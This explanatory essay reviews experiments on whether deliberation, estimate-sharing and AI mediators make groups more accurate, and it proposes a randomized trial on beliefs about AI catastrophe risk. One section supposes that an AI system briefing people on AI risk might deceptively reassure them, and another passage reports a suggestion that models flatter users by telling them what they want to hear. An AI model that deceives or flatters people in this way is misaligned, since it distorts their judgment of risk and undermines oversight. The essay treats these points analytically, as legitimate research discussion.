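Tournaments, polls and assemblies differ in who takes part, what they read and how they talk, so comparing their results can't show which of these differences mattered. No one can yet check whether an estimate of catastrophe by 2100 has become more accurate, either. Researchers avoid both problems with experiments that change one feature at a time and ask questions with known answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants had less at stake than people who debate AI professionally, but the experiments show when groups judge better than individuals and when they only agree more.

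### Exchanging numbers without talking

In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to get judgments from experts without holding a meeting. As in MIT's survey on AI risks, the experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, a senior or talkative member can't dominate, and people can change their minds without losing face. In an early study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest at the start and about twice the lowest at the end, but nobody could tell whether the final estimates were accurate.

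In 2017, Joshua Becker and colleagues tested a simple version of Delphi on questions with known answers, such as how many candies were in a container. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) describes the design. The researchers put 1,360 people into 34 groups of 40, asked them for three estimates on each question and paid them for accuracy. In 13 groups, each person saw the average answer of four others between rounds. In another 13, one person was at the center and everyone else was connected only to that person. In the remaining eight, people saw nobody else's answers.

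In the groups with equal connections, the average moved toward the truth because people who started closer to the right answer changed their answers less. Suppose the right answer is 100, Ann says 110 and Ben says 210. If Ann keeps her answer and Ben moves halfway toward it, their average falls from 160 to 135. In the groups with a central person, the average moved toward that person's answer, even if it was wrong.

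This mechanism may not work for AI risk. It depends on the people who hold firm being closer to the truth, as they tend to be on a question about candies, but those who hold firm on the probability of extinction may just be more committed to their views. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration hardly changed their minds, which doesn't show that they were better informed.

Exchanging numerical estimates can also improve accuracy among people who share a political bias. In Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, groups of only Democrats or only Republicans answered factual questions, such as how much unemployment changed under President Obama, and could revise their answers after seeing those of other members. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), individual beliefs became 35% more accurate. Each party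 also moved closer to the other, although neither saw the other's answers. The same research group had earlier found that exchange between Democrats and Republicans could remove their disagreement about climate trends.

These like-minded groups avoided group polarization, probably because they exchanged numbers instead of arguments and were rewarded for accuracy. The facts also moved both parties' estimates in the same direction. Worried AI researchers exchanging estimates for 2100 would have no such reward, and facts would guide their estimates much less.

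It also matters whether people share probabilities or only yes-or-no answers. In *Probabilistic Social Learning Improves the Public's Detection of Misinformation* (2020), participants judged whether news stories were true. Some told their peers only "true" or "false", and others gave a probability. Those who were wrong at first improved more when they exchanged probabilities. The gap between the political parties also shrank, which did not happen when participants exchanged yes-or-no answers. People discussing AI should therefore share their probability estimates as well as which camp they belong to. Two people who put the risk at 8% and 12% almost agree, but one might identify as moderate and the other as concerned.

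### Talking in small groups

The best evidence for discussion comes from an experiment with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires, reported in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). Each person first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

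The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. After discussion, individuals' errors fell by 31%. On questions the groups had not discussed, a second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so extra thinking time doesn't explain the gain.

Discussion improved accuracy only when the answers of several groups were combined. The answer from one five-person group, or the average from two, was no better than the average of the same people's individual answers. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but pushed different groups further apart, and averaging across groups then canceled many of their mistakes. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said they had reached agreement mostly by sharing arguments and reasoning together, rather than by averaging their numbers or following the most confident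 person.

Other experiments have been less favorable to discussion. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) compared it with a Delphi-style exchange. The study randomly assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20 that either chatted online for three minutes or spent the same time seeing one another's numerical answers and revising their own. The average answer improved in 54% of the chat groups and 45% of the groups that exchanged answers, and neither figure differed significantly from 50%.

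The effect of chat depended on members' first answers. Chat improved 69% of the groups in which most first answers lay on the same side of the group average as the truth, but only 40% of those in which most lay on the other side. Groups tended to follow their most talkative member, and talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. In effect, each group followed a random member, who probably came from the majority.

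This is a problem for AI risk, where most people give low estimates and a few give high ones. Suppose 15 people in a group say 1% and five say 25%, for an average of 7%. If the dominant member is random, there is a 75% chance that they said 1%. Open discussion would then tend to lower the average, whether the best estimate was 2% or 20%. The calculation is rough because the experiment used quantities instead of probabilities, but it is a good reason to recruit equal numbers from each camp and give everyone the same speaking time. Becker and colleagues suggest using small groups with overlapping members, so that nobody can influence everyone at once.

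Whether equal influence helps a group depends on how its members' first answers are spread. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few people made wild overestimates, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because a plain average gives wild answers full weight. Equal influence worked better when first answers were more evenly spread.

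The choice of scale determines which probabilities count as outliers. If three people put the risk at 10% and a fourth puts it at one in 100 million, their average is 7.5%. Averaging their log odds and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.19%. The median is 10% on either scale. Organizers should therefore choose how to combine answers before seeing them, and the median is a sensible default when a few people give extreme answers.

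Discussion also helps less when everyone already has the same information. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate about a little-known technology and chose between two statements. Some then discussed their choice with others for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. These participants had all just read the same debate, whereas the people in Buenos Aires could pool what each of them remembered. The AI researchers and skeptics of 2023 were probably more like the debate readers, since many of them already knew the main arguments.

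### When errors move together

Averaging works because mistakes in different directions cancel out, but it can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. Knowledge Problem's *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* quotes a 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in which people saw others' estimates and revised their own. Their answers became more alike, but the average did not become more accurate, so the narrower range could be mistaken for a sign that the group had learned something.

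The cost of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose each group's typical error is *s*, and the errors of any two groups have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of *m* groups is

*s* × √((1 − ρ)/*m* + ρ)

If four groups make independent errors, averaging their answers halves the typical error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes only about 21% of the typical error, and even averaging an unlimited number of groups would remove 29%.

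Navajas and colleagues found the same pattern. Averaging revised answers from people from different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of answers from people from the same groups.

Ten panels on AI that read the same briefing and question the same three experts therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent opinions. Organizers could have different pairs of opponents write the briefings, and record every panel's answers before the panels see one another's. The 2022 tournament recorded teams' forecasts before showing them to other teams in the final stage, though many of its experts had probably already read the same things.

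### AI as mediator or informant

Language models can now do much of the work that makes deliberation expensive. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. The system drafts statements the whole group might accept, using predictions of how each member would rank them. The members then criticize the leading draft, and the system revises it.

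The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions often moved closer together. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample gave similar results. Satisfaction and agreement are suitable measures for questions about what a society should do, but they don't show that a group would estimate a probability more accurately. A group split between estimates of 0.1% and 25% could endorse a statement that AI risk "deserves serious attention" without either side changing its number.

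People may also avoid discussions that an AI runs. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described tasks such as summarizing contributions or checking facts to 1,850 Germans, and randomly varied whether they said a human or an AI would do each one. People were 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) less willing to take part when the task was assigned to an AI, and they rated the quality of the deliberation 0.29 points lower. They particularly disliked having AI summarize and organize arguments, which experts consider one of its most promising uses. They minded AI fact-checking much less.

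The penalty was larger among people who rated AI as riskier on a scale that included existential threats. The results imply a drop of about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average, and about 0.13 for someone one standard deviation less worried. An AI-run forum on AI risk could therefore lose many of its most worried participants before it began, which would lower its average risk estimate even if nobody changed their mind. However, the respondents had only read descriptions, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that people who try AI mediation may like it more, as participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did.

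Language models can also inform people one at a time. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether this changes opinions in the same way as a deliberative poll. Their participants talked with one of six models for about ten minutes, and 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the 65 proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the earlier polls. The control group, which talked about travel, showed no such pattern.

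The conversations with AI did not, however, narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. That gap had shrunk by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the deliberative polls, but it was essentially unchanged after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more often than a human opponent would, though they did not test this. By using deliberative polls as their benchmark, they also assume that the polls change opinions for the better. That assumption is reasonable for judging whether an influence is legitimate, but opinions that match the poll results may still be wrong.

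Two AI advisers that disagree may help readers more than one. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers, and readers' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that defended one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. The comparison is not decisive, because the second group started ten points higher, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance with about 100 people in each condition.

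#### When the subject is AI itself

An AI system that briefs people on AI risk has an unusual conflict of interest. The company that trained it may lose money if the public demands strict rules, or gain if its product sounds powerful. Human experts can have similar conflicts. But one of the main disputes about AI risk is whether advanced systems will deceive people about their aims. Someone who thinks they might can't treat a system's reassurance as ordinary testimony.

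Two people who disagree about whether a model is deceptive can reasonably respond very differently to the same briefing from it. Suppose an honest model would give a reassuring briefing 70% of the time if no catastrophe is coming and 30% of the time if one is. A listener who puts the risk at 25% should drop to 12.5% after hearing reassurance. Now suppose that if a catastrophe is coming, there is a 50% chance that the model is deceptive and would always reassure. The chance of hearing reassurance before a catastrophe then rises from 30% to 65%, and the listener should drop only to about 24%.

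A conversation with a chatbot is also evidence of what AI can do. Someone impressed by its answers may conclude that powerful AI is close, or that such a helpful system can't be dangerous, without considering any of its arguments. A control group that talks to the chatbot about travel would help isolate this effect. Researchers could also give everyone the same text and tell half of them that a person wrote it.

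Consulting several models may not provide independent advice. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between the six models' effects on opinion, although participants rated some models as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. If the models share a mistake about AI risk, every group that consults them may adopt it.

The safest use of AI is to find sources and prepare drafts that people from both camps then correct, as the researchers did in the dispute about minority faces. Organizers should be more cautious about letting an AI talk privately with each participant, because no opponent is there to object.

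### Choosing features for AI risk

The projects on AI risk have used most of the features that these experiments support. But the 2022 tournament, the 2023 collaboration and the expert panel did not randomly assign participants to work with or without a particular feature, so none of the features has been tested on AI risk.

| Feature | Status | Use on AI risk so far |
|---|---|---|
| Private estimates first | Tested elsewhere, with mixed results | Tournament and 2023 collaboration |
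| Mixed groups | Tested elsewhere | Later stages of the tournament, 2023 calls |
| Stating the other side's case | Similar exercise tested elsewhere | 2023 calls |
| Splitting the question into steps | Tested elsewhere, on quantities | Some participants' own reasoning |
| Agreed near-term tests | Untested as a way to change minds | 2023 crux questions |
| Repeat measurement | Tested elsewhere, little effect alone | Expert panel |

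Asking participants for private estimates before the discussion takes almost no effort and gives researchers a baseline that no one else has influenced. Participants should give their final estimates privately too, since a person may concede a point aloud to be polite. Organizers could also share the estimates without saying which camp each came from. That might help, because participants in 2023 said they would learn mostly from their own side, but nobody has tested it on AI risk.

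The case for mixed groups is strongest when people exchange arguments. Like-minded groups can improve by exchanging numerical estimates on factual questions, but in conversation they hear mostly one side. Carro and colleagues saw a related problem in three-judge panels of AI models. When all three judges were copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 19% and 26%. The difference between the two kinds of panel was not statistically significant, and human panels may behave differently.

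Some indirect evidence suggests that stating the other side's case improves judgment. In 1984, Charles Lord and colleagues repeated their capital punishment experiment but told some students to ask themselves how they would have judged each study if it had found the opposite. This removed most of the bias, while telling students to be fair did not. An AI skeptic could do the same with a safety test by asking whether she would still call the method weak if the model had passed. The 2023 participants instead summarized each other's views, and there is no evidence on whether this improved their estimates.

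Splitting a question into steps helps people find where they disagree, but small errors can accumulate. A person who gives each of five steps a 40% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets an overall probability of about 1%. At 50% per step, it is about 3.1%. If people guess slightly too high, or slightly too low, at every step, the final answer can be off by a factor of three. Half of the participants should therefore list what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and the other half what must go right to prevent one. A large difference between the two halves' answers would show that they depended heavily on the method.

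Near-term tests give both sides something they can eventually score. The 2023 collaboration developed measures for choosing good cruxes, but researchers don't know whether people who write down in advance how they will respond to an event then respond that way. Kahneman expected them to find excuses not to. Researchers could easily check by asking them again afterward.

The results for the undiscussed questions in Buenos Aires suggest that asking people again does little by itself to improve their estimates. Asking again is useful for checking whether a change lasts.

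### A trial of discussion and reading

A randomized trial could measure how much of any change in belief comes from talking to opponents, which the 2023 project left open. The organizers would recruit people who know something about AI but don't work on its risks, such as civil servants, journalists and engineers. Half would put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 under 1%, and half over 10%. Everyone would take the survey twice before the trial, two weeks apart, and the second answer would be the baseline, to guard against regression to the mean.

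The organizers would then randomly assign people from each camp to one of three conditions:

- **Discussion:** They read a briefing that a skeptic and a concerned expert wrote together, then meet for three two-hour sessions in moderated groups of six, with three people from each camp.
- **Reading only:** They get the same briefing and spend the same number of hours reading further material and writing about it alone.
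- **No contact:** They only answer the surveys, on the same dates as everyone else.

Comparing the discussion group with the reading group shows what conversation adds, and comparing the reading group with the no-contact group shows the effect of the written arguments alone. News should affect all three groups equally.

#### How many people it needs

The main outcome would be how far each person moves, in log odds, toward the other camp. The organizers would treat any answer below one in a million as one in a million, so that a few tiny numbers don't dominate the result. An average movement of 0.5 is a reasonable minimum to look for. A shift of that size would take a skeptic from 1% to 1.6% and a concerned participant from 25% to 17%.

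Suppose that individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.5. This is a guess, and a pilot study should check it. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 between two conditions, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.5² ≈ 141 people

People who talk to one another also tend to change together, so six people in one group provide less information than six separate people. A correlation of 0.1 between their changes would multiply the variance in the discussion condition by 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. That raises the required sample to about 176 people per condition. If a fifth drop out before the last survey, the organizers need to start with 220 per condition, or about 660 in all. Adjusting for two main comparisons would bring the total to about 800.

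Small expert projects therefore can't settle the matter. With 11 people in each condition, a trial could reliably detect only an average movement of about 1.8 in log-odds, or a sixfold change in a person's odds. Few people change their minds that much in eight weeks. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people to detect a medium-sized effect. They recruited 507, and several of their comparisons were still inconclusive.

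A trial with hundreds of leading AI researchers is probably impossible, but a smaller group of experts could join at randomly chosen dates. Those still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

#### Scoring and follow-up

Everyone would also forecast whether each of about 40 events will happen within six months, such as an AI system passing a particular evaluation, a company reporting a serious loss of control, or a government adopting a specific rule. Groups would discuss a random half of the questions, so researchers could compare them with the undiscussed half, as in Buenos Aires.

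The organizers would score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If an event happens, a person who said 70% gets a penalty of 0.09, and a person who said 40% gets 0.36. The organizers would need many questions, because adding participants would not reduce the effect of luck when there are only a few events. Before each discussion, participants would also record how the most important events would change their estimates of catastrophe.

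Six months after the last session, participants in all three conditions would answer the original survey again, identically worded. A random half of them would give odds instead of percentages in every round. The organizers would also ask about confidence and policy, and have members of each camp judge summaries of their own case without knowing which side wrote them. To limit dropout, the organizers could invite the no-contact group to its own discussions after the final survey.

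If discussion and reading produced the same change, organizers could save a lot of money by sending people a good briefing instead of holding discussions. If the discussion groups converged more than the people who only read, but scored worse on the near-term questions, that would suggest discussion had increased agreement but reduced accuracy.
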